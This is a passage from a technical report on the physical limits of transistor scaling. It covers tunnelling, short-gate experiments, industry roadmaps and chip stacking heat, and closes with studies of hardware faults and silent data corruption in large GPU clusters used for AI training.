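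The resistance rose exponentially with distance while tunnelling carried the current, then linearly once electrons mainly climbed over the barrier. The change occurred at distances of about 3 to 9 nanometres. With silver electrodes, it occurred at 3.5 nanometres when they were on top of the layer and at 6.9 when they were at the edge. The shortest distance was 3.1 nanometres, with scandium electrodes on top.

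That shortest length applies only to n-type transistors. The best p-type contact, palladium at the edge, gave a minimum of 5.6 nanometres. CMOS needs both types, so by this measure the p-type transistor would limit how short a complementary pair could be.

Nanowerk's *Atomic simulations reveal how far transistors can shrink* (2026), based on a KAIST press release, says the result reduces the length at which electrons stop leaking to below 4 nanometres. Electrons still leak over the barrier at that length, so this overstates the result. Lowering the barrier shortens the crossover length partly by letting more electrons over the barrier. The simulated junction also had no gate, so the simulation could not test how well a transistor would turn off. Kim and colleagues nonetheless treat the crossover as a fundamental limit, arguing that tunnelling takes control away from the gate. The silicon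 wires that Prentki and colleagues simulated suggest that some control can survive at shorter lengths. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their method underestimates band gaps, so their comparison of metals is more reliable than the exact lengths.

Another problem with single-layer materials is that they bond weakly to other materials, leaving a tiny gap, whereas silicon bonds firmly to its oxide. According to *Device-scaling constraints imposed by the van der Waals gap formed in two-dimensional* (2025), the gap reduces leakage through the insulator but weakens the gate's influence and adds resistance at the metal contacts. Many insulators therefore miss the roadmap's targets, even though the channel itself would be good enough.

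### Short transistors in the laboratory

Experimenters can detect tunnelling by cooling a transistor until little thermal leakage remains. Kawaura and Baba (2003), in *Direct Tunneling from Source to Drain in Nanometer-Scale Silicon Transistors*, studied silicon devices with gates 8 to 52 nanometres long at temperatures from 25 to 300 kelvin. At low temperatures the leakage depended only weakly on temperature, and their calculations showed that tunnelling from source to drain caused it. Kawaura and Sakamoto, in *Electrical Transport in Nano-Scale Silicon Devices*, observed the tunnelling clearly in an 8-nanometre device and predicted a limit of around 5 nanometres.

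*MoS2 transistors with 1-nanometer gate lengths* (Desai, Madhvapathy and Sachid, 2016) describes a transistor with a much shorter gate, a carbon nanotube about 1 nanometre across, beneath a channel of molybdenum disulfide two layers thick. An electron microscope image of a slice through a similar device confirmed the structure. The current changed tenfold for every 65-millivolt change in gate voltage, and the on current was about a million times the off current.

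The barrier in this transistor was much longer than 1 nanometre because electric fields spreading from the sides of the nanotube emptied more of the channel. Desai and colleagues calculated an effective length of about 3.9 nanometres in the off state. With their effective mass of 0.55 times that of a free electron and a 0.3-electronvolt barrier, the tunnelling formula gives an electron about one chance in 60 of crossing 1 nanometre and one in 11 million of crossing 3.9. The experiment is consistent with the view of Markov and colleagues that very short gates work by producing longer barriers.

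It was also far from a logic transistor ready for a chip. It relied on a second electrode under the whole device to make the regions on either side of the gate conduct well, and the researchers held this electrode at 5 volts in their main measurements. Raising the drain voltage by 1 volt shifted the threshold by about 0.29 volts, so the drain still strongly influenced the barrier. The researchers positioned the flakes of molybdenum disulfide individually, and performance depended heavily on their thickness. A 12-nanometre flake needed about 170 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, and a 31-nanometre flake would not turn off at all. In early 2026 Peking University announced another device with a 1-nanometre gate, which worked at 0.6 volts. It was a ferroelectric transistor, which is useful as memory because its insulator keeps its electrical polarisation.

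Silicon transistors have reached a gate length of 6 nanometres in a design much closer to production. In 2024 Intel researchers presented silicon transistors of both types with the gate wrapped round a thin ribbon. Gianfagna (2024), in *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM*, explains that they built test devices with a single ribbon each, isolated from the silicon underneath, to measure the ribbon's dimensions and current accurately. The ribbons were as thin as 1.5 nanometres. Thinning them reduced the drain's influence on the barrier, but Semiconductor Digest reports that thinning below 4 nanometres brought very little further gain.

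Natarajan, in *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip*, calls the performance at 6 nanometres excellent. This is Intel's own assessment, but it fits the simulation by Markov and colleagues, in which 6-nanometre silicon still switched well. The gate was too short to fit the usual stack of materials for setting the threshold voltage, so the researchers had to tune a single metal to bring the threshold close to its target. Chips need transistors with several different thresholds, so lack of space may become a problem before tunnelling does. Tung (2025), in *SEMIDV*, proposed a 4.5-nanometre gate at 0.45 volts based on a simplified simulation, but nobody has yet shown that such a transistor can be made in quantity.

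### Transistors that use tunnelling

Tunnelling can also turn a transistor on, which offers a way round the 60-millivolt minimum. That minimum comes from the long tail of high-energy electrons in the source. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons cross from the valence band of one material into the conduction band of another, but only when the two bands overlap in energy. The band gap cuts off the tail, so a small change in gate voltage can end the overlap and stop the current abruptly.

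Tunnelling transistors have usually carried too little current to be fast. MIT EECS's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics* describes a version made from gallium antimonide and indium arsenide, in upright wires 6 nanometres across. It switched more sharply than the conventional limit allows and performed about 20 times better than similar tunnelling transistors, because confining electrons in such narrow wires strengthened tunnelling through a very thin barrier. The narrow wires also made the devices hard to reproduce, since a variation of 1 nanometre can change how a device behaves.

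Natarajan wants transistors that perform well at less than 0.3 volts and lists the tunnelling type among the candidates. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut the energy CV² by a factor of about 5.4. A transistor that used 1,000 kT at 0.7 volts would use about 180 kT at 0.3 volts, which is above the simple 75 kT estimate for rare thermal errors but below the 600 kT estimate for voltage-based logic. Tunnelling transistors can avoid the leakage problem that stopped the voltage from falling, but thermal noise would still limit how low it could go.

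### Ageing, noise and single atoms

Engineers can learn little about how a transistor will behave after years of use by measuring it when new, so they apply a higher voltage than normal, often at about 125°C, and track the damage. Charge gradually becomes trapped at defects in the insulator and shifts the threshold voltage. The shift typically grows as a small power of time. If it grows as the sixth root of time, a shift of 5 millivolts after three hours becomes about 28 millivolts after ten years. Part of the shift disappears within moments of removing the stress, so slow measurements underestimate it.

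A single trapped electron can measurably shift the threshold voltage of a very small transistor. If the gate is 12 nanometres long and surrounds a ribbon with a perimeter of 50 nanometres, with insulation equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide between them, one electron trapped near the channel shifts the threshold voltage by about 8 millivolts. Halving the gate length doubles the shift. A defect that repeatedly captures and releases an electron makes the current jump between two levels, which is called random telegraph noise. Some defects have several times the average effect because they lie above the path that carries most of the current.

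Defects also help electrons through the insulator. An electron can tunnel to a defect halfway across and then tunnel the rest of the way. If the chance of tunnelling straight through is one in 10 billion, the chance for each half is about one in 100,000. Stress creates more defects until enough of them line up to form a conducting path, and the insulator breaks down. Fewer defects can bridge a thinner insulator, which makes the time of failure less predictable.

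Single atoms make transistors differ from one another even before they age. Manufacturers add dopants, atoms of other elements that supply charge carriers, and these land at random. A channel measuring 12 by 20 by 5 nanometres, with a dopant concentration of 5 × 10^18 per cubic centimetre, contains six dopant atoms on average, typically give or take two or three. Designers of recent transistors largely avoid this variation by leaving the channel undoped. But even with only 10^15 stray dopants per cubic centimetre, about one channel in 800 would contain one, which is more than a million channels in a chip with a billion transistors.

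### From one good device to billions

A laboratory can demonstrate a new transistor with one good device, but a processor needs nearly all of its transistors to work. In June 2026 the Belgian research centre imec, with the chip companies ASML and TSMC, announced transistors made from single-layer materials on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*, reports that 94 per cent of them worked, with gates 28 nanometres long. A year earlier, Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) described a simple processor from Fudan University with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. For an even chance that all 5,900 work, each must have about a 99.99 per cent chance of working. For 100 billion transistors without spares, the same odds require a failure rate of no more than about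 seven in a trillion.

Working transistors must also resemble one another. Suppose their threshold voltages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts. The highest and lowest thresholds would typically be about 47 millivolts from the average in a laboratory sample of 100 transistors, and about 134 millivolts from it among 100 billion. A transistor whose threshold was 134 millivolts too low would leak about 80 times as much as the average transistor if its current changed tenfold every 70 millivolts.

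A threshold that is too high slows a transistor, especially at low supply voltages. With a 0.7-volt supply and an average threshold of 0.3 volts, the slowest of the 100 billion transistors would lose about a third of the voltage that drives its current. With the 0.45-volt supply Tung proposed, it would lose about nine-tenths. Chips that run on very low voltages therefore need either far more uniform transistors or slower clocks.

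Lifetimes are harder still to establish from a few devices. If the insulator in each of a billion transistors is equally likely to break down at any moment, the first breakdown comes about a billion times sooner than the average. For the first to come after ten years, the average transistor would have to last 10 billion years. If the chance of breakdown instead rises in proportion to age, as it may in a thicker insulator, a typical life of about 300,000 years would be enough. Engineers cannot wait that long, so they break a few hundred devices at high voltage and extrapolate. The resulting estimate depends heavily on the statistical curve they fit. One breakdown does not always stop a circuit from working, because the first conducting path often carries only a small current.

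## What manufacturers have built, and what they plan

The chips that manufacturers have built provide another test of these predictions. The industry has also published forecasts for decades, which we can compare with what it built. Many of the best known appeared in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), sponsored by chip industry associations in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) succeeded it in 2016.

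### How the transistor changed shape

Chipmakers first tackled tunnelling through the gate insulator by switching to high-k materials. The hafnium-based materials they chose have a relative permittivity of about 20, compared with 3.9 for silicon dioxide, so the gate controls the channel about as well through a 5-nanometre layer as through 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide.

Manufacturers keep a thin film of silicon dioxide under the new material. Thinning or removing this film slows the electrons and makes the transistor less reliable, according to the ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2011). Half a nanometre of silicon dioxide under 2 nanometres of the new material acts like about 0.9 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Doubling the new material's permittivity would reduce that only to 0.7, so further increases in permittivity bring diminishing returns.

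The drain's influence on the channel was a separate problem, which engineers countered in flat transistors by adding more dopants to the channel. This increased tunnelling between energy bands and made transistors differ more from one another. The fin transistor needs few dopants because its channel is a thin upright wall of silicon with the gate on three sides. Intel introduced fins in 2011. According to TSMC's *Transistor Structure*, the Taiwanese manufacturer adopted them in 2014, and they allowed a significantly lower supply voltage. Fins also carry more current in a given area. A fin 50 nanometres tall and 6 nanometres thick has 106 nanometres of surface under the gate, measured around its cross-section, but takes up a strip of chip only about 30 nanometres wide.

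The newest production transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate wraps all the way round each one. Samsung introduced this gate-all-around design in its "3 nm" generation in 2022. Intel followed with 18A and TSMC with N2, both "2 nm" class processes. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* reports that N2 is in high-volume production and 18A has entered manufacturing.

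A common approximation shows why covering more sides helps. The drain's influence fades over a distance of roughly

λ ≈ √(3 t_ch t_ins / N)

where t_ch is the thickness of the channel, t_ins is the thickness of silicon dioxide that would act like the insulator, and N is the number of sides the gate covers. For good control, the gate has to be about six times as long as λ. With a channel 6 nanometres thick and an insulator equivalent to 1 nanometre, the shortest good gate is about 25 nanometres long if it covers one side, 15 if it covers three and 13 if it covers all four.

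Once the gate covers all four sides of the channel, it can get shorter only if the channel or the insulator gets thinner. Gate length varies with the square root of channel thickness in the formula, so halving the gate length means cutting the channel to a quarter of its thickness, or 1.5 nanometres in this example. Intel's experimental 6-nanometre transistors used ribbons that thin, but thinning them below 4 nanometres brought little benefit, so the formula is only a rough guide.

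### The leakage forecast

In the early 2000s many engineers expected leakage to overtake switching as the main use of power in a chip, because threshold voltages were falling with each generation. Taur assumed that leakage rises tenfold for each 0.1-volt drop in threshold. At that rate, lowering a threshold from 0.3 to 0.21 volts makes each transistor leak about eight times as much when it is off. A few more generations of such reductions would have made fast chips unusable.

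The forecast failed because designers stopped lowering the threshold once further leakage would have raised total power. They also used leaky transistors sparingly. ITRS engineers noted in 2011 that the fastest, leakiest type was typically a small minority on a chip, used mainly where a delay would slow the whole circuit. If one transistor in ten leaks ten times as much as the rest, the chip leaks 1.9 times as much as it would with no leaky transistors. If all of them were leaky, it would leak ten times as much. Designers can also cut the power to idle parts of the chip.

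To avoid that outcome, manufacturers gave up much of the expected speed. The 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of 28.8 gigahertz by 2016 (Kahng, *ITRS-2001 Overview*). IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) put the actual figure for 2020 at 3.1 gigahertz.

Power also limits how much of a chip can work at once. The ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) explains that the number of logic gates on a mobile chip was doubling with each generation while its power budget stayed the same. Even if each gate uses 30 per cent less energy, the share of gates that can run at the same time falls by nearly 30 per cent. Engineers call the parts that must stay off "dark silicon".

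### Where gates stopped shrinking

Roadmaps repeatedly forecast shorter gates than manufacturers later built. The ITRS's *2012 Update Overview* (2012) projected a gate length of 7.5 nanometres in 2024, and extending that trend by two years gives about 6 nanometres in 2026. The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2013) still forecast gates below 10 nanometres in the 2020s, with channels less than 2 nanometres thick. Three years later, the IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) projected that gate length would settle at around 12 nanometres.

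| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ITRS 2001: 9 nm gates | 2016 | Not reached by 2026 |
| ITRS 2012: 7.5 nm gates | 2024 | Not reached by 2026 |
| ITRS 2013: channels of indium gallium arsenide and germanium | 2018 | Leading chips still rely mainly on silicon |
| IRDS 2016: gate length settles near 12 nm | 2020s | Consistent with events so far |
| IRDS 2016: 24 nm between gates | about 2024 | About 48 nm in 2026 |
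| IRDS 2020: stacked transistors | 2028 | Imec now expects them around 2033 |

Manufacturers now publish few dimensions, so the evidence on present gate lengths is less direct than the table may suggest. Jones (2025) complained in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC's main technical paper on N2 did not even give the spacing between gates. But Nanowerk reports that transistors in the "2 nm" era are still larger than 10 nanometres, and no manufacturer has announced a production gate shorter than that.

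Gate length therefore levelled off at more than twice the 5-nanometre limit simulated in *The fundamental downscaling limit of field effect transistors*, before tunnelling from source to drain became severe in silicon. IRDS attributed the 12-nanometre minimum to the gate's weakening control of the channel. Manufacturers met other obstacles first, so the production record can't be used to test whether 5 nanometres is the right figure for the tunnelling limit.

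Shorter gates would also save less space than they once did, because contacts and insulation now take up most of the spacing between gates. IRDS projected in 2020 that the spacing would settle at 38 nanometres, with a 12-nanometre gate and a contact about 14 nanometres wide, which leaves 12 nanometres for insulation. At today's spacing of 48 nanometres, shortening the gate alone from 12 to 6 nanometres would fit only about 14 per cent more transistors into a row.

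Contacts are hard to shrink because narrower ones have more resistance. ITRS engineers estimated in 2011 that resistance at the source and drain reduced a transistor's current by about a third. By 2016 the IRDS estimate was 40 per cent or more.

The 2016 forecast of a 24-nanometre spacing left only 1 nanometre for insulation if the gate was 12 nanometres long and the contact 11. The forecast probably depended on upright transistors, in which current flows vertically, so a longer gate takes up no extra area. The same roadmap expected these in the early 2020s, but manufacturers chose transistors with horizontal sheets instead.

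### Density without shorter gates

Chip designers work with standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that perform simple logic. A cell's width depends on the spacing between gates, and its height depends on how many parallel wires, or tracks, must run across it. Manufacturers can therefore fit more logic into the same area by making cells shorter, even if the gates stay the same distance apart.

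Over several generations, Intel has shrunk its cells mainly by making them shorter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, the gate spacing in Intel's high-performance cells went from 60 nanometres in Intel 7 to 50 in Intel 4, and stayed there through Intel 3 and 18A. Cell height fell from 408 nanometres in Intel 7 to 180 in 18A. Multiplying spacing by height gives a rough measure of cell area, which shrank by a factor of 2.7. Closer gates alone would have shrunk it by a factor of 1.2.

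Intel made cells 25 per cent shorter between Intel 3 and 18A, even though it slightly widened the spacing of the wires in the lowest layer. This was possible partly because 18A delivers power from the back of the chip, which frees space on the front for signal wires.

Imec expects most future gains to come from shorter cells too. Tom's Hardware gives the main dimensions in its 2026 roadmap, and the last column here multiplies spacing by height:

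| Generation | Approximate date | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 |

By this measure, logic would become about 3.2 times as dense between 2026 and 2038. Density would double roughly every seven years, far more slowly than under Moore's law. From A10 onwards the height per track hardly changes, so nearly all the reduction in cell height comes from using fewer tracks.

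To make cells that short, imec plans to stack transistors, starting with the A7 generation. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks the n-type and p-type transistors of a CMOS pair, so the pair needs little more area than one of them. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) reports that Intel's experiments with the design reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent. The roadmap extends to about 2041, when atomically thin materials might replace silicon in the channels of the stacked transistors.

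TSMC presented a working circuit in 2024, according to Semiconductor Digest. It was an inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, and its gates were 48 nanometres apart, the same as in today's "2 nm" class. Mass production is harder, partly because the contacts to the lower transistor have to be deep and narrow, which adds resistance and capacitance. Its expected date has slipped by about five years since 2020, so imec's later dates are best read as targets.

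### TSMC's schedule

TSMC's plans cover a shorter period and include figures for power. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the schedule that the company announced in April 2026:

| Process | Volume production | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | 15–20% less than N2P | 1.07–1.10 times N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | 25–30% less than N2 | about 1.2 times N2 |
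| A13 | 2029 | no figure given | about 1.06 times A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | less than A16, but no figure given | higher than A16, but no figure given |

N2P is a slightly faster version of N2. A16 and A12 are mainly for AI and other data-centre chips and deliver power from the back of the chip, while A14 and A13 are aimed mainly at phones and personal computers. The savings in the table therefore can't simply be multiplied together. A customer can also use the improvement to gain speed, which for A14 means running 10 to 15 per cent faster than N2 at the same power.

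TSMC moved A16 from 2026 to 2027. It said the process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production depended on customers. A14 appears to be on schedule. Chief executive C.C. Wei said on TSMC's July 2026 earnings call that test devices had reached close to 90 per cent of their target performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. The company still expected mass production in the second half of 2028.

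These savings are the manufacturer's own figures, and they are not always consistent. For N2, TSMC announced 30 per cent less power than the previous generation. Jones measured the bars on a graph TSMC showed at a 2024 conference and found an improvement of 55 per cent. The graph did not appear in the final published paper. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because using 30 per cent less power for the same work means doing 43 per cent more work per joule.

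If TSMC delivers what it promises for A14, chips made about three years after N2 entered production will do 33 to 43 per cent more work per joule than N2 chips. At that rate, efficiency from manufacturing alone would double every six to seven years. IRDS projected in 2016 that each generation would cut the energy of a switching event by about 36 per cent, but by 2020 had lowered that figure to 11 per cent. TSMC's figures are closer to the 2016 projection, although the comparison is inexact because they also include improvements in circuit design.

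### Why stacking traps heat

Stacking increases the number of transistors above each square millimetre of chip but not the area through which heat can leave. If stacking a pair of transistors cuts its area by 30 to 50 per cent without changing its energy use, the heat from each square millimetre rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Sheets inside a wraparound gate also lose heat slowly, because the insulation around them conducts heat much less well than solid silicon. Cooling is already a concern without stacking. Intel says 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, has 20 to 40 per cent better thermal resistance.

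The problem grows faster when whole layers of circuits sit on top of one another. Suppose that each of n layers produces heat q per unit area, that all of it leaves through one face of the stack, and that each layer has thermal resistance R. Heat from the farthest layer has to cross every other layer, and the layers nearest the cooler carry heat from all those behind them. The temperature difference across the stack is

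ΔT = qR × n(n + 1)/2

Two layers therefore give three times the temperature difference of one, and four layers give ten times. With n layers, the cooler also has to remove n times as much heat. If each layer produces 100 watts per square centimetre, four layers produce 400, which is in the range of several hundred that Zhirnov and colleagues considered the practical limit for a flat chip. Hot transistors also leak more current, which adds heat.

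Memory is much easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment. Flash memory with 96 layers was in volume production by 2020, according to IRDS. Imec plans to use this difference in the 2030s by putting logic, fast memory and power circuits in separate layers, each made with the process that suits it best.

Heavily used logic would have to run more slowly to limit its heat. In the 2020 roadmap, each generation reduces a circuit's area by 28 per cent but its switching energy by only 11 per cent. At a constant clock speed, the heat per unit area therefore rises by about 24 per cent per generation and nearly triples after five. IRDS projected that processors could run at 2.9 gigahertz in 2034 if cooling allowed, but would average only 0.8 gigahertz if the heat per unit area could not rise. Once a chip reaches its cooling limit, adding transistors lets it do more work per second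 only if each operation takes less energy.

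## Faults recorded in large working fleets

Once heat limits how much work a single chip can do, more computing power has to come from more chips. Faults that are rare on one chip become routine across a-large fleet. Companies that train large AI models have published records of these faults, and the records give some evidence about whether quantum effects cause them.

### Interruptions during training

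Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Thousands of GPUs usually work on each step together, and none can start the next step until all have finished, so one failure can stop the whole job.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes such failures in detail at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The company's training of a language model on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of the stops. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. More than 90 per cent of the time still went to useful training.

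These figures amount to one interruption per 5.8 years of running a single GPU. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes, and a job on a million about every 3 minutes.

Other clusters have had quite different rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs, or one failure for every 11 months of GPU operation. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a GPU alone at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or 9 to 11 years. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports later experience at Meta, where a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that rate would mean an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but the paper estimates one every 18 minutes. The 30-minute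 figure lies between the two.

Engineers can also reduce the fault rate. Faults in the GPU's own computing circuits caused 148 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, but only 50 of the 678 in the later job. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to work on specific kinds of failure and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. By the later job, memory attached to the GPU had become the largest single cause of interruptions.

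### Errors that raise no alarm

Most of these faults crash a program or produce an error message. In silent data corruption, the hardware gives a wrong result without an error signal. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. In the later job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical errors, and each investigation took engineers several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a fault that took more than eight hours of stress testing to locate.

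Meta estimates that about one device in a thousand has a silent fault, compared with one in a million for random bit flips like those cosmic rays cause. At the higher rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones, and a group of 1,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data, typically eight for every 64. If one bit flips, the mismatch between data and check bits shows which one, and the memory can restore it. The usual codes can also detect two wrong bits, but can't correct them. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that three or more flips may go unnoticed, and that the codes don't protect against errors during a calculation or on unprotected connections. If a processor adds two correct numbers wrongly, the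 memory generates check bits that match the wrong sum.

### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

The most detailed evidence on faulty GPUs comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs from its clusters that had produced silent errors. Tests before deployment caught only 25 per cent of them. Another 25 per cent were found within two months, 10 per cent within six months and 40 per cent after about a year.

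Zheng and colleagues conclude that silent faults often develop as GPUs age. The stronger evidence is that error rates usually rose after a GPU began to fail. The dates alone are weak evidence, because a fault that rarely causes an error can go unnoticed for months, and 40 per cent of the 23 GPUs is only about nine.

Some faults appeared far more often than others. When the researchers reran the work that had triggered an error, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, while the rarest fault appeared in one in 100 million replays. Many faults also depended on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. Four GPUs made errors when multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI training. All four gave correct results in two common 16-bit number formats, but each failed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. In another test, a GPU made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges.

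Standard tests use artificial workloads that may never produce the conditions that trigger an error. A widely used stress program found 20 per cent of the defective GPUs, and hardware diagnostic tools found 30 per cent. Even a program that searches for inputs likely to expose faults found only 37.5 per cent. Counts of corrected memory errors did not help identify the faulty GPUs, which ran at normal temperatures and clock speeds.

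Engineers often mistake a silent fault for a software bug. In one investigation, engineers at ByteDance started ten training runs from the same saved state. In six of them, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, suddenly jumped at points that varied between runs. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same point each time.

Zheng and colleagues therefore built SDCHunter, a system that repeats the training work on different GPUs and compares the results. The comparison requires healthy GPUs to agree to the last bit, which they normally don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which varies in a large cluster. ByteDance fixes the order and records all random choices during training, which changes the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent.

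When training goes wrong, SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same saved state and data. Each half contains groups of GPUs that hold complete copies of the model. The software computes short numerical fingerprints of the data passing between stages of the model, and a mismatch shows which group to suspect. If there is no majority, it adds another copy of the model on spare machines. Operators can then remove the suspect group and resume training within an hour. Afterwards, SDCHunter compares that group with a healthy one layer by layer until it reaches the first wrong result, which identifies the faulty GPU.

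SDCHunter found every GPU that ByteDance had confirmed as defective, but it may miss GPUs with faults that nobody has noticed. It caught 91 per cent of errors that the researchers inserted deliberately. The initial comparison also covers fewer than 100 training steps, so it would probably miss the rarest faults.

ByteDance has a separate system that checks calculations continuously during training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe how it checks a product of two matrices A and B. Adding up each row of the product should give the same totals as multiplying A by the row totals of B:

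(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 is a column of ones. Computing the right-hand side takes far less work than the full multiplication. Another check uses calculations that the training software already performs twice to save memory.

In 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Only three had caused a visible failure. Thirteen of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, as operators removed the faulty GPUs. If the same 10,000 GPUs ran throughout, which would take nearly five months, about 1.3 in every thousand were faulty, close to Meta's estimate.

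ByteDance's results amount to one silent data corruption incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, compared with one per 3.5 million in the Llama 3 run. At these rates, a million GPUs would have one every two to four hours. The Llama 3 rate may be too low, because Meta counted only incidents that interrupted training.

### Defects, ageing, radiation and timing

Radiation can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but the next particle will most likely strike a different chip. All 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPUs, so lasting hardware faults must have caused most of them. This sample is too small to rule out radiation as an occasional cause. If radiation caused 15 per cent of incidents, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among 18. Altenbernd and colleagues also consider radiation-induced errors comparatively rare at ground level.

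In one GPU, wrong values appeared at regular intervals across a large matrix, and Lei and colleagues traced them to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit. Other circuits in the same unit gave correct results from the same inputs. In another GPU, faulty memory flipped a single bit, and error correction failed to catch it. A third GPU with a memory fault passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

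It is harder to tell whether such a fault dates from manufacture or developed later. Heavy training workloads can expose weaknesses that factory tests would miss (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026). Some of the faulty machines in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) had passed their initial checks and began to fail only after use in training. The manufacturer's analysis of ByteDance's GPUs suggested that repeated heavy use had gradually changed the resistance of the computing circuits. Laboratory ageing tests instead measure charge trapped in the transistor's insulator, but either change can slow a circuit.

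A slow circuit may then make timing errors. At 2 gigahertz, a signal has half a nanosecond to arrive before the next clock tick. If it normally needs 95 per cent of that time, a 6 per cent longer delay makes it late, and the next circuit may read an old value. Such errors would depend on the data, because signals take different paths for different numbers. They would also depend on voltage, temperature and clock frequency, as Meta reports that silent faults do. On two of ByteDance's GPUs, adding monitoring software lowered the error rate, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a change in how the work ran. These observations are consistent with timing errors, but proof would require measuring delays inside the faulty chips.

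Fleet data can show which chip made an error, and sometimes which arithmetic unit, but not whether tunnelling played a part. Tunnelling might contribute indirectly, because leakage adds heat, and electrons that tunnel into defects can help wear out the insulator. To find out, engineers would have to examine the failed circuits or measure how their errors changed with voltage and temperature.

However, the errors were concentrated in a few servers, which is evidence against a universal physical limit as the main cause. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from silent and numerical errors to seven servers out of about 4,000. If the errors had occurred at random, nearly all 37 would have been on different servers. Tunnelling and thermal noise occur in every transistor, so if the design had reached either limit, errors would appear throughout the fleet. The clustering suggests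 flaws in particular chips, possibly including spots where an insulator is unusually thin.

### What silent errors do to a model

Ma and colleagues, at Harvard and Amazon, paired each of 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. To measure the errors from individual calculations, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones before the next calculation. The worst machine got about 2.9 per cent of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while three machines made no errors in this test.

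They also measured the effect on the gradient, the set of numbers the training software uses to adjust each parameter. The error never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct gradient. When the researchers let errors build up over many steps, the parameters drifted away from those of the healthy model, but the loss remained almost identical, so an operator watching only the loss would not have noticed the fault.

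The drift did not necessarily make the models worse. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing model on question-answering tasks. Most of the resulting models did about as well as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than if the training data had been reordered. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model scored zero on a test where the version from a healthy machine scored 91 per cent.

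Each of these models ran entirely on one faulty machine. In a large cluster, averaging with thousands of healthy machines would dilute most small errors, but a single infinite value would make the whole average infinite.

Altenbernd and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, studied large errors by flipping chosen bits on a healthy GPU during matrix multiplication. Their 16-bit format uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven for the digits. In their first experiment, flipping a sign or digit bit had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flipping an exponent bit had a measurable effect only if it changed the number by a factor of at least 256. Errors were much more harmful during the gradient calculation than while the model was making predictions.

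Training software usually scales down any gradient that is too large by dividing it by its size, but this safeguard could make an error worse. If an error makes the size infinite, the division sets the whole gradient to zero, and a large cluster would lose the work of every GPU on that step.

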